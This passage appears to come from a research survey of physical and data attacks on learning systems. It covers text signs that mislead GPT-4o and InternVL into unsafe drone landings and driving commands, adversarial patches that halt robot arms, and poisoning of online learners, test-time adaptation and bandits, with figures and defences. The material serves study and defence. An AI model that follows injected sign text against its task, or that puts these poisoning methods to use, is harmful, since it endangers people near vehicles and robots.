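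A sign that simply states an order often fails, so an automated search chooses the sign's wording and appearance by testing candidates on sample images. In one example, a driving model ignored a sign and stopped for pedestrians, but obeyed a sign with the same wording in different colours. Wording matters more overall. For drone landing with GPT-4o, the attack's success rate was 6.3% with poor wording, 25.5% with good wording in plain colours and 72.8% after the search adjusted both.

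The table shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted, with and without a sign. The pictures in the simulated image tests were not used to design the signs.

| Test | Model | Without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, simulated images | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% |
| | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving, recorded street images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
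| Finding a police car from a drone, simulated images | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% |
| | InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Drone landing, full simulated flights | Not stated | 0% | 92% |
| Small real car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small real car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The driving test used DriveLM, a system that asks a model a series of questions about the road before choosing an action. Press reports gave success rates of 81.8% for DriveLM and 68.1% for drone landing. The drone-landing figure comes from the first version of the paper, and the current version gives 72.8%. The current figures for both tests were measured on the same images the researchers used to design the signs.

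The 92% figure for drone landing comes from a closed-loop test, in which the drone's decisions affect what its camera sees next. Without a sign, the simulated drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-strewn roof, the drone landed there in 92% of flights, despite changes in height, angle and light. This is better evidence than a score on single images, since a real drone gets many chances to change course, but the test covered only one pair of roofs in one simulated city.

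In the real-car test, a second vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The percentages seem to be based on the model's commands for photos from the car's camera, not on actual collisions. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but it gave more weight to the sign, which it cited as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

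InternVL was usually harder to mislead than GPT-4o, and Burbano and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o reads text better. If so, better models could be more vulnerable, unless they also get better at judging which instructions to follow. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

Burbano and colleagues argue in slides from 2026 that these agents need to read signs. Making the model ignore text would be a simple fix, but it would create a different danger, because a car could then ignore a road worker's "stop" board.

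### Patches and objects against robot arms

Vision-language-action models produce movements directly, without generating a written command first. Attackers usually target these models with patterns rather than words. Unlike a backdoor trigger, these patterns don't require earlier tampering with the model.

Most earlier patch attacks on such models were white-box, according to Han and colleagues. Their own attack also has a black-box form, in which the attacker sees only the movements the model predicts. It uses an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures instead of coloured noise. The ball in the table comes from *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which optimised the texture of a sphere with a radius of 3 cm against two other models, RDT and Pi0.

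| Attack | Access | Where | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (Han and colleagues) | White-box | Simulation, OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0% |
| Patch (Han and colleagues) | Black-box | Simulation, OpenVLA | 76.5% | 14.0% or 20.7% |
| Ball (Yang and colleagues) | Black-box | Simulation, tidy table | RDT 57%, Pi0 75% | RDT 26%, Pi0 36% |
| Ball (Yang and colleagues) | Black-box | Simulation, clutter and changing light | RDT 34%, Pi0 35% | RDT 2%, Pi0 2% |
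| Ball (Yang and colleagues) | Black-box | Real two-armed robot, five tasks | RDT 43%, Pi0 60% | RDT 18%, Pi0 28% |
| Patch (Wang, Han and colleagues) | Some inner workings | Real arm, two tasks | 72% and 58% | 12% and 8% |

Han and colleagues call their second black-box result "physical" because they designed the patches on a model trained with real-robot data, but they ran the trials in simulation. They also put a patch on a real arm but did not report a success rate. The best real-robot figures therefore come from Yang and colleagues and from Wang, Han and colleagues, who ran each of their two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without.

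Black-box attacks can still require many queries or a lot of computing time. By default, Han and colleagues' attack queries the model about 205,000 times for each patch. An attacker could hardly send that many queries to someone else's robot unnoticed, but could easily run them on a private copy of an openly released model. Yang and colleagues' optimisation took about a week on one high-end processor.

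Another difficulty is that any unfamiliar object might confuse a robot. Han and colleagues checked this with a harmless patch, which raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. That is a large increase, but their black-box patches produced far higher failure rates of 86.0% and 79.3%. Yang and colleagues compared their ball with an empty space rather than with a plain ball, so some of the reported drop may be due to clutter. Clutter probably doesn't explain most of it, since less thoroughly optimised textures had much smaller effects, in one case reducing RDT's performance on the tidy table by only 8 percentage points instead of 32. The real-arm test by Wang, Han and colleagues also lacked a harmless patch for comparison.

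Yang and colleagues' most dramatic claim is that the ball cuts success to nearly zero in complex scenes, where the models completed only about a third of the tasks without it. In percentage points, that drop was about the same as on the tidy table or a little smaller.

### What a physical attack has to survive

Recent experiments give some idea of how much distance, angle and light limit a physical attack.

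An object's distance from the camera matters because it determines how much of the image the object fills. In white-box simulations by Han and colleagues, a patch that covered 1% of the image or less had a modest effect, but the robot failed 77% of tasks when the patch covered 2%, and 99% when it covered 5%. A flat patch that fills 4% of the image at one metre fills only 1% at two metres, so it could do much less harm from there. Larger objects don't always do more harm. Yang and colleagues found that a ball with a radius of 5 cm did less harm than one of 3 cm, because the larger ball often went partly out of the frame as the arm moved.

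An attack designed for a single view works less well from other angles. When Burbano and colleagues optimised a landing sign separately for each image, the signs succeeded 84.4% of the time on those images but only 48.4% on new scenes. Signs designed for many images at once succeeded 72.8% of the time on those images and 71.4% on new scenes, so the attacker gives up some success in the ideal view to get a sign that works from others. The test on a real robot arm by Wang, Han and colleagues is less informative about angle, because they mounted their 18 cm patch facing the camera.

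The evidence on light and weather is thinner. Burbano and colleagues photographed their printed signs in good and poor light, and the signs worked in both. They simulated rain with a digital filter, which lowered the success rate against GPT-4o in the police-car task from 91% to 80% but raised the rate against InternVL from 66.5% to 76.5%. It's hard to see why rain would help an attacker, so the difference may be mostly noise. None of these tests used a wet, creased or dirty sign.

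Extra cameras give only limited protection. On the tidy table, Pi0's success rate fell by about 40 percentage points when all three of the robot's cameras could see the ball, and by about 19 when only one could. The cameras on the robot's wrists were more vulnerable than the one above the table, probably because the model relies on them for precise work.

Other kinds of sensor are a more serious obstacle. Ink on paper doesn't change the distance a laser scanner measures to a wall. If a vehicle's software uses that measurement to block any command that would cause a collision, a sign can still send the vehicle the wrong way but is less likely to make it crash. The systems in these experiments had no such independent check, and other researchers have attacked laser scanners directly.

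The main objection to this research is that its targets aren't commercial vehicles. Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models in small or simulated vehicles, and OpenVLA fails about a quarter of its simulated tasks even without an attack. No company would sell a car that failed that often. A commercial vehicle is also likely to have several kinds of sensor and software that can override its planner. The success rates in these papers therefore don't measure the chance of hijacking a car on the street.

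Burbano and colleagues reply that commercial drone controllers already let people run off-the-shelf models, and that training a model for a specific job doesn't by itself protect it against attack. They leave the effect of such training to future work. Their reply seems right for drones and hobby robots, where an owner can connect a general-purpose model to real motors with little in between. For commercial cars, it shows only that safety needs testing. Testing matters even for extremely capable systems, since KataGo had no known weakness of this kind until somebody trained an opponent to look for one.

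### When the object is gone

Han and colleagues show that a fixed policy can recover when an attack ends. In their experiment, a real robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket. When they brought a printed patch into view, the arm moved as the attacker intended and then stayed still. It resumed its task when they took the patch away and stopped again when they brought it back. The policy's weights never changed, so the arm's behaviour depended only on what was in the picture.

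The physical effects can outlast the patch. In the gripper example, if the policy halves the error at each step, a 2 mm error shrinks to almost nothing within five steps of the attack's end. If the policy doesn't correct errors, the gripper stays 100 mm off course.

A system that learns in use may also have stored its experience of an attack. Suppose the bread-carrying robot trains on recordings of its own work. The patch may do no lasting harm if the robot discards failed attempts, but if it keeps them as examples to imitate, it could learn to stop halfway to the basket even when no patch is there. A drone that counts any completed landing as a success could learn to prefer the roof with the debris. Learning from an attack can also be useful, as it was for Gleave and colleagues' runner, but the researchers knew which games were attacks and chose the runner's training accordingly.

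Burbano and colleagues assume that an attacker may take the sign down afterwards to remove the evidence, but the robot's camera will probably have recorded the sign. If the robot no longer learns, the recording is evidence that investigators can find, but a robot that is still learning may train on it before anyone has looked at it.

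## How can an attacker steer a model that learns from a stream of inputs?

A robot that trains on recordings of an attack can keep misbehaving after the attacker has left. The simplest learners with this weakness are classifiers that learn from a stream of examples. Some streams include labels, which are supposed to give the right answer for each input. When there are no labels, the model adapts using its own predictions.

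### How one false example moves a classifier

Most research on labelled streams uses a method called online gradient descent. After each example, the learner takes a small step that reduces its error on that example:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇ℓ(wₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

Here w stands for the weights, η for the step size, x for the input and y for its label. The loss ℓ measures how badly the prediction fits the label, and its gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss grows fastest. Suppose a classifier sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1, by the sign of w·x. With the common "logistic" loss, the update becomes

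wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η·yₜxₜ / (1 + exp(yₜwₜ·xₜ)).

The update grows with the model's error, so it is small when the model's prediction already matches the label and large when it doesn't. In a model with a single weight of 1, a step size of 0.5 and an input of 1, the true label, +1, raises the weight to 1.13. The false label, −1, lowers it to 0.63, a change nearly three times as large.

Wang and Chaudhuri let an attacker alter at most K of the T examples in a stream. In their semi-online setting, the attacker tries to maximise f(w_T), the error rate of the final model. In their fully online setting, it tries to maximise the sum of f(w_t) over the stream.

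The best time to alter examples depends on the attacker's goal. An altered example's effect fades as the model learns from unaltered data, so an attacker who cares only about the final model usually does best by making changes near the end. An attacker who wants errors throughout gains more from early changes, because they affect every model that follows. In the fully online setting, the most effective attack overall could alter a run of examples at the start and then others at regular intervals, to keep unaltered data from undoing the damage.

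Attackers who used the order of the inputs did more harm than one who ignored it or one who only flipped labels, except on a very simple artificial data set with two features. Wang and Chaudhuri also found the semi-online setting easier to attack, probably because the final model depends heavily on relatively few examples. They suggest averaging many recent models instead of using the latest one, but they did not test this.

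### Planning without seeing the future

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the whole stream in advance. In their work on online data poisoning, Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption and treat the attack as a control problem, like keeping an aircraft on course in changing wind. The thing to be steered is the model. At each step the attacker sees the current weights θₜ and the new data point zₜ, which together make up the state. The attacker's control is the altered point aₜ, which the learner receives instead of zₜ:

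θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ)

The function f is the learner's update rule, for example a step of gradient descent. Each step has a cost for the attacker,

g = (size of the change from zₜ to aₜ) + λ · (distance of the model from the attacker's target),

and the attacker tries to minimise the expected total, E[Σ γᵗg]. The number λ sets how much the attacker cares about the target compared with the size of the changes, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

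The attacker can't calculate this expectation without knowing what data will come. Zhang and colleagues' attacker therefore guesses future data from past data, plans a series of changes, makes only the first and then plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Another version uses reinforcement learning to train an attack policy on 1,000 earlier data points, then applies it without further planning.

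Zhang and colleagues also tested a "greedy" attacker, who minimises only the cost of the current step, in the clustering experiment that showed how little an attacker loses by not knowing the future. The genuine data came from two groups centred on −1 and +1. The learner began with its cluster centres at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3. The greedy attacker's total cost was 3,372, only slightly below the 3,643 for no attack and far above the 1,265 for an attacker who planned ahead.

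A simplified calculation with one cluster shows why the greedy attacker fails. Suppose honest readings average 1, the attacker wants the centre at 3, and the learner moves the centre 1% of the way towards each reading. The attacker's penalty at each step is d² for shifting a reading by d, plus ten times the squared distance between the centre and 3. With the centre at 2, the shift that minimises the penalty for that step alone is about 0.1. It moves the centre up by 0.001, while honest data pull it down by 0.01. The centre keeps falling until the two effects balance at about 1.18. Holding the centre at 3 would carry a penalty of 4 per step, compared with 40 for leaving it at 1. But getting there takes large early shifts whose benefits come later, and the greedy attacker doesn't count later benefits. In the real experiment, the planning attacker made large changes early on and then smaller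 ones to keep the centres in place.

The pattern held in ten tests on real data. An attacker who could plan 80 steps ahead matched an all-knowing one in all seven tests that allowed that much planning. In all ten, the greedy attacker did only slightly better than no attack.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the attacker loses by guessing the distribution of the data. If the guess differs from the true distribution by ε, the extra cost is at most γCε/(1 − γ)², where C is the highest possible cost of one step. With their γ of 0.99, that is 9,900Cε. But the total cost can never exceed 100C, so the limit is useful only when ε is below about 0.01, and the experiments are much better evidence.

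This attacker still knows the exact weights and the update rule, and can alter every data point. Outsiders rarely have so much access. However, *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* describes an attack by someone who has the data for just one of the tasks a model learns in turn, and no access to the model or the other tasks' data.

### A sudden collapse after quiet preparation

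The attacks described so far lower a model's accuracy step by step, which gives an operator time to notice. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that delays the visible damage. The attacker first makes the model unusually sensitive to a particular batch of data while keeping its accuracy almost the same. When the model then trains on that batch, its accuracy drops sharply.

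A new batch normally helps because a step that reduces the error on it also reduces the error on other data. To a first approximation,

L(θₜ₊₁) ≈ L(θₜ) − β∇L(θₜ)·∇ℓ(θₜ),

where L is the loss on held-out data, ℓ is the loss on the new batch and β is the step size. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and L falls. During the preparation, the attacker keeps L nearly constant but tries to make the product strongly negative for the batch to come. With a step size of 0.1, a product of 2 lowers the loss by 0.2, while a product of −30 raises it by 3.

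Pang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their model had reached 83.38% accuracy. A thousand preparatory updates lowered it to 82.09%, and a single update on an unaltered batch then cut it to 27.66%. Without the preparation, one poisoned batch lowered accuracy only to 72.07%.

These figures, including the fall to 27.66%, come from a simulation of federated learning, in which the attacker alters the updates that devices send to a server. Few attackers would have such direct access to a model's updates. An attacker who could alter only the training images did much less damage. In one such test, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 70.1% in the last step, and the largest falls were about 12 points. When the attacker altered a tenth of the images in each batch, the fall was about 6 points. Some of the image tests also involved changing a setting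 in the training software during the preparation, which an attacker who only supplies images couldn't do.

Even so, the preparation shows why gradual change is hard to notice. It lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, but an operator who measures accuracy on 1,000 held-out images gets a standard error of about 1.2 points. The operator would also have to rule out a harmless change in the data as the cause. Accuracy is also the wrong measure here, because two models with the same accuracy can react very differently to the next batch.

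Limiting the size of each update reduces the damage, but tight limits also slow learning from honest data. Accuracy fell to 27.66% under a loose limit, compared with 69.5% under a limit ten times tighter and 81.0% under one a hundred times tighter. The attack also relies on the last update taking effect before anyone tests it. An evaluation like the one Cursor runs on each new version of Composer would easily catch such a collapse, though it could miss the preparation for it.

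### Filtering out suspicious examples

An operator can also try to discard false examples before the learner uses them. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri analysed several such filters, assuming that the attacker knows exactly how they work.

Suppose positive examples lie around +1 and negative ones around −1, so that a good classifier has a positive weight. To make the weight negative, the attacker needs examples whose labels are on the wrong side of zero, such as an input of −0.8 with a positive label. A filter that rejects only very large inputs accepts this example, because honest negative examples are just as large. A filter that accepts positive examples only within 0.5 of +1 rejects it, and every positive example it accepts pushes the weight in the right direction. If the operator widens the permitted distance to more than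 1, the filter also accepts positive labels on inputs slightly below zero, which the attacker can use.

With more than one feature, the choice of distance matters a great deal:

| Filter | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Whether the input is larger than a set limit | Always permits a fast attack |
| Distance to centre | How far the input is from the average of its class, in any direction | Stops attacks only if the permitted distance is small enough |
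| Slab | How far the input is from the average of its class, along the line between the two class averages | The most effective in the experiments |

The researchers prove that, against the size filter, the number of false examples the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. Each halving of the distance to the target model therefore takes about the same number of examples. Lowering the size limit slows the attacker but also removes honest data.

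The slab filter ignores differences that have little to do with telling the classes apart, so it can be strict about those that matter for this without rejecting every unusual input. In tests where the attacker added false examples at the end of the stream, the filter could block the attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

In more realistic tests, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream, at random positions, and the researchers counted errors as the model processed the stream. The error rate was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean data, so even a good setting discarded 10% to 30% of it. The discarded examples are the unusual ones, which a system that has to adapt to changing conditions may need most.

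How much a filter helps also depends on how hard the task is. The researchers prove this with two extreme cases, both with only a size filter and one false example for every ten clean ones. In the easy case, the input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Every clean example shows the model the whole rule, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In the hard case, there are 10,000 features, and each clean example gives information about only one of them. A false example can shift all 10,000 weights a little, while a clean one corrects only one. The attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

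In the experiments, too, the filters worked best on a small medical data set with nine features, where clean data quickly undid the damage. They worked worst on film reviews, where attacks that got past the weaker filters caused more errors than there were false examples.

The main weakness of these results is that they assume the operator has some clean data at the start, from which to calculate the class averages. The attacker can't change those averages, but they go out of date if the stream changes. If the operator then recalculates them from the stream, the attacker can influence the filter as well as the model. According to the paper on single-task poisoning, many standard defences have a related problem because they assume that only a small fraction of the data is false. False data can be a small fraction of the whole stream but a large fraction of the batch that the model is learning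 from.

Defences published in 2026 don't remove the difficulty. Hu and Duan proved that one family of continual learners can fail if an attacker strikes in a fixed share of rounds. They also give a defence that verifies tasks against each other, and prove that it works if the number of attacked tasks grows more slowly than the total, so that attacks become an ever smaller share. That guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who keeps striking in a fixed share of rounds. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested adversarial training, which means training on deliberately altered examples, for learners that process data from networks of connected devices. At the highest poisoning rate, the best F1-score (a measure of accuracy that combines missed and false detections, with 1 as the maximum) was 0.904 against flipped labels and 0.933 against added noise. The best learner was different for each attack, so an operator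 who doesn't know which attack to expect has no obvious choice.

### How a model adapts without labels

An attacker can steer test-time adaptation by choosing the inputs, even though there are no labels to corrupt. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of adaptation in image classifiers, using images with fog, blur or noise that the classifiers weren't trained on. Two ways of adapting are especially common.

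One is to recalculate normalisation statistics. Many neural networks contain layers that rescale a signal x before passing it on:

output = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the signal's mean and variance during training, γ and β are learned weights, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Like the car in fog in the earlier example, the adapting model replaces the training mean and variance with those of the images it is receiving now.

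When a model uses batch statistics, its prediction for each image depends on the other images in the batch. Suppose a signal is about 1 for a speed-limit sign and about 3 for a stop sign, and the model classifies a sign as a stop sign if its signal is above the batch's average. Four legitimate images with signals of 1, 3, 1 and 3 have an average of 2, so the model classifies them all correctly. If an attacker adds two images with signals of 8, the average rises to 4 and the model misreads both stop signs, even though the legitimate images and the learned weights haven't changed. The error ends with the batch if the model recalculates the statistics for every batch, but carries over to later batches if it keeps a running average.

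The other common method makes predictions more confident. The model calculates the entropy of its prediction,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability it gives to class k. Entropy is high when the model is unsure and zero when it is certain. A prediction of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67, while one of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33. A method called TENT adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy of each batch. This often helps, because a decent model's first guess is usually right. But if the guess is wrong, the update makes the model more certain of the error. Since γ and β apply to every image, an update on one user's images changes the model that the next user gets.

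In a cloud service, the attacker and the victim can be two customers who share a model. A car that adapts by itself doesn't share its model with other users, but images from one street can affect how it reads signs on the next.

### The first attacks on test-time adaptation

Researchers published the first attacks of this kind in 2023. The Distribution Invading Attack by Wu and colleagues showed that a small fraction of malicious images in a batch could control how the model adapts, according to *FedPoisonTTP* (2025). In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) assumed a weaker attacker, who can send images to the model but can't see its weights or its answers. This attacker knows which adaptation method the model uses and designs the images using a separate model trained on similar data.

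In the paper's best-known result, ten poisoned images lowered a model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The model used DUA, a method that keeps running averages of the normalisation statistics. (The paper's introduction attributes the drop to another method, TTT, but the results section shows that it occurred with DUA.) The attack on DUA needed no separate model, because the poisoned images were ordinary images with random noise. This makes the result more worrying in one way, since a faulty camera could presumably have a similar effect. It also suggests that DUA was fragile to begin with, at least with these settings.

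TTT was also easy to attack. It adapts by rotating each image and training the model to recognise the rotation, and it changes far more of the network than the other methods do. On blurred images, accuracy fell from 61.9% before adaptation to 30.9% after 50 poisoned images. Attacking TENT took many more poisoned images. After 40 batches of 200, its accuracy had fallen by 12.5 points on foggy images and 15.2 points on images with altered contrast.

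Most of the damage was temporary. On blurred images, a DUA model that had received 500 poisoned images returned to an accuracy of about 66% after 500 clean ones. When the clean images came first and the poisoned ones last, it ended at about 44%. Receiving many clean images first gave little protection. One TTT model gained 8.5 points from 5,000 clean images, then lost 22.6 points after 100 poisoned ones. Cong and colleagues point out that even a temporary loss could cause an accident, and leave the search for irreversible damage to future work.

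Reducing the number of colours, resizing images at random and compressing them did not stop the attack. Adversarial training did, but it lowered normal accuracy and made each pass through the training data about 13 times slower.

### Testing more realistic attackers

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that this early work exaggerated the danger. Wu and colleagues' attacker could read the model's current weights and see other users' images. Cong and colleagues' attacker could deliver all the poisoned images before normal use began. A real customer of a cloud service can't see the weights or other users' images, and has to send images while other people are using the model.

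The attacker in Su and colleagues' study knows only the model's original weights, which are public for many widely used models. The attacker sends images to the live model, uses its predictions to keep a private copy up to date, and creates poisoned images with that copy. The attacker also keeps the statistics these images produce inside the model close to those of normal images, so that the damage carries over to other people's images. One version makes the model reject the right answer but remain very unsure which other answer is correct. Another makes it confident in a wrong answer, which gets past methods that ignore uncertain predictions.

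The researchers modified the older attacks to follow the same rules and tested seven adaptation methods on a version of CIFAR-10 with heavy blur, noise and other distortions. The table shows how often the model misclassified honest users' images. Without adaptation, the error rate was 43.8%.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Cong and colleagues' attack, adapted | The stronger of Su and colleagues' two attacks |
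|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 22.4% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 17.8% | 34.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that test-time adaptation is more robust than people had believed. Their results support this much less for TENT and RPL, which did far worse under attack than a model that never adapts, than for CoTTA and ROID, which hardly suffered from any of the attacks tested. The older attacks became weaker under realistic rules, but a new attack designed for those rules was very strong against the simplest methods.

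The size of the risk also depends on how well the model would do without adapting. On distorted images from ImageNet, a much larger collection, the attack raised TENT's error rate from 63.5% to 78.0%. The model without adaptation was wrong 82.1% of the time, so adapting was slightly better even under attack. On a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, TENT did worse than no adaptation even without an attack.

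Some of the new assumptions still favor the attacker. By default, the attacker supplied half of the images and could change each pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness range, compared with the limit of about 13% that Cong and colleagues had set. Few customers supply half of a service's traffic, and changes of 30% can be easy to see, so the highest error rates in the table probably overstate what an ordinary user could do.

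Keeping the model's current weights secret protected it very little. Against TENT, an attacker with a private copy of the model caused an error rate of 73.9%, and one who could read the live model's weights caused 73.6%. Secrecy helped EATA more, with error rates of 45.2% and 52.3% respectively. The private copy works only if the attacker can see the model's predictions. A car doesn't normally show passers-by its class probabilities, so this attack would be harder on the street than against a cloud service.

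### What makes some methods robust

To find out why some methods did so much better, Su and colleagues started with simple entropy minimisation, as in TENT, and added one protection at a time.

| Protections | Error, confident wrong answers | Error, unsure answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Ignore uncertain predictions | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Also require consistent answers on altered copies of each image | 24.0% | 20.1% |
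| Also average the model over time | 20.2% | 19.8% |

Ignoring uncertain predictions helped most against the attack that relies on uncertainty. Requiring consistency helped against both attacks, because the random alterations disturb the attacker's carefully chosen pixels. Averaging over time means keeping a second copy of the model that moves only 0.1% of the way towards the adapting model at each update. Ten bad updates can then replace only about 1% of the copy, but the copy also adapts more slowly.

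Together, the three protections brought the error rate almost back to the 19.7% that TENT had without an attack. Resetting a random 1% of the weights to their original values also helped on its own, but it added nothing to the other three. These results are encouraging, but neither attack was built to get around all three protections at once.

Error rates over all users also miss narrowly targeted attacks. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes earlier attacks as easy to notice because they damage predictions in general or for a whole class of images. Its own attack tries to change the model's answers for individual images chosen by the attacker, while affecting other predictions as little as possible. When these aims conflict, success takes priority over stealth. The attack needs no access to the original training, and it creates something like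 a backdoor in a clean model while the model is in use. An operator who tests the adapted model on a standard set of images could find nothing wrong unless the set included one of the attacker's targets.

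## How can false rewards steer a system that learns by trial and error?

A system that learns by trial and error never finds out how good its other options would have been, unlike a classifier with labelled data. The simplest such system is the bandit, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each round it picks one of several options, or "arms", and receives only that option's reward. Companies use bandits to choose news articles and advertisements. The delivery robot that chooses between two corridors is also a bandit, with the delay as a negative reward.

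A bandit faces the same choice in every round, whatever it picked before, so attacks on it are easier to analyse than attacks on a robot that works through a task in many steps. Researchers usually judge a bandit by its regret, the reward it loses over time by not always taking the best option.

### How a bandit explores

The learner keeps an average of the rewards it has received from each option. It also has to explore, because one unlucky result could otherwise stop it from ever trying the best option again.

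Under a rule called epsilon-greedy, the learner picks an option at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average reward. Designers usually let ε shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number. If ε is exactly 1/t, the learner picks at random about 10 times in the first 10,000 rounds and only about 7 more times by round 10 million.

Another rule, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each option a score and picks the highest:

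score = average reward + 3σ√(log t / N)

Here N is the number of times the learner has tried the option, σ measures how widely rewards scatter around their average, and log is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. With σ = 0.1, an option that the learner has tried once by round 10,000 gets a bonus of 0.91, and one that it has tried 100 times gets 0.09. If the learner stops trying an option, its bonus grows by only about a third between round 10,000 and round 10 million.

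Both rules therefore try poor options less and less often, which keeps regret low and also limits how much the attacker has to alter the rewards.

### Lowering every reward except one

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) consider an attacker who sees which option the learner picks and what reward it earns, and who can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to pick a target option in nearly every round. The paper defines the attack cost as the total size of the changes.

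An "oracle" attacker knows the true average reward of every option. Whenever the learner picks something other than the attacker's target, the attacker lowers the reward by the difference between that option's true average and the target's, plus a small margin. The attacker leaves the target's rewards unchanged. The target is then the best option according to the rewards the learner receives, and a good learner soon finds it.

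Suppose two options have true average rewards of 1 and 0, and the attacker wants the second, the target, to look better by a margin of 0.1. The attacker lowers each reward from the first option by 1.1, so that it averages −0.1. If the learner tries the first option 50 times in 10,000 rounds (an assumption for illustration), the attacker changes rewards by a total of 50 × 1.1 = 55, and the learner loses 9,950 in real reward. The attacker could instead raise the target's reward by 1.1, but would have to do so in all 9,950 rounds in which the learner picks it, for a total change of 10,945. Lowering the first option's rewards takes about 1/200 as much change because the attacker acts only when the learner picks that option, which a successful attack makes rare.

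Jun and colleagues prove that this works against any learner whose regret grows no faster than log T, where T is the number of rounds. As T grows, the share of rounds in which the learner doesn't pick the target shrinks toward zero. The total amount by which the attacker must change the rewards also grows like log T, so it is only about 75% larger over 10 million rounds than over 10,000.

### When the attacker doesn't know the averages

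A real attacker wouldn't know the true averages, and guessing a fixed amount to subtract is unreliable. In the example, subtracting 0.9 leaves the better option ahead at 0.1, so the attack fails. Subtracting 5 works, but against epsilon-greedy it changes the rewards by more than four times as much in total as subtracting 1.1.

The attacker in Jun and colleagues' main result keeps a private record of every reward before altering it. When the learner picks a non-target option, the attacker subtracts just enough to hold that option's average, as the learner sees it, below the target's average by a safety margin of 2β, where

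β = √((2σ²/N) · log(π²KN²/3δ)).

K is the number of options, N is how often the learner has tried the target, and δ is the risk the attacker accepts that some estimate is off by more than its β. With two options, σ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.62 after one try of the target, 0.11 after 100 tries and 0.02 after 5,000. The attacker starts with a wide margin to be safe and narrows it as the evidence builds up.

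Against epsilon-greedy, the cost again grows like log T. Against UCB, the attacker adds a further fixed margin, Δ₀, and with high probability the learner then picks other options at most

(K − 1)(2 + 9σ² log T / Δ₀²)

times. For two options, 10,000 rounds, σ = 0.1 and Δ₀ = 0.1, that is 85 times, so the 50 in the example is a reasonable size.

In a simulation with two options whose average rewards differed by 0.1, the attack made an epsilon-greedy learner pick the worse option, which was the target, in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. A UCB learner picked the target in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 without the attack.

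These were toy problems in which the attacker could make a reward as low as necessary. That freedom matters most at the beginning. The UCB attacker leaves the first reward from each option alone, so if the better option earns 1 on each of its first two tries, the attacker can only bring the average down to −0.1 by changing the second reward to −1.2, a value that a star rating or click count could not take.

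### How cheap an attack can get

If there is no limit on the size of a change, an attacker can steer UCB with an even smaller total change to the rewards by making the other options look much worse from the start. In the two-option example with σ = 0.1, a margin of 0.1 allows up to 85 tries of the better option and a total change of about 94, while a margin of 0.91 allows at most 3 tries and a total change of about 6. Both totals leave out the allowance for noise. With the best margin, the total change grows like the square root of log T, but the attacker has to know T in advance to choose that margin.

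Zuo (2020) removed that condition in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*. The attacker widens the margin exponentially each time the learner returns to a non-target option, so the learner hardly ever returns. In simulations of a million rounds, the learner tried the better option no more than twice. With true average rewards of 1 and 0 and σ = 0.1, the attack changed the rewards by a total of 2.4, compared with 129.4 for the method of Jun and colleagues. The total was 13.9 against Thompson sampling, a popular rule that picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best.

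Zuo also proves that no attack on UCB or Thompson sampling can do much better, because the minimum total change to the rewards grows at nearly the same rate. Attacking epsilon-greedy requires larger total changes in the long run, growing at least like log T. Epsilon-greedy explores at random, however bad an option looks, so one huge change can't stop it from trying that option again, and the attacker has to keep altering rewards.

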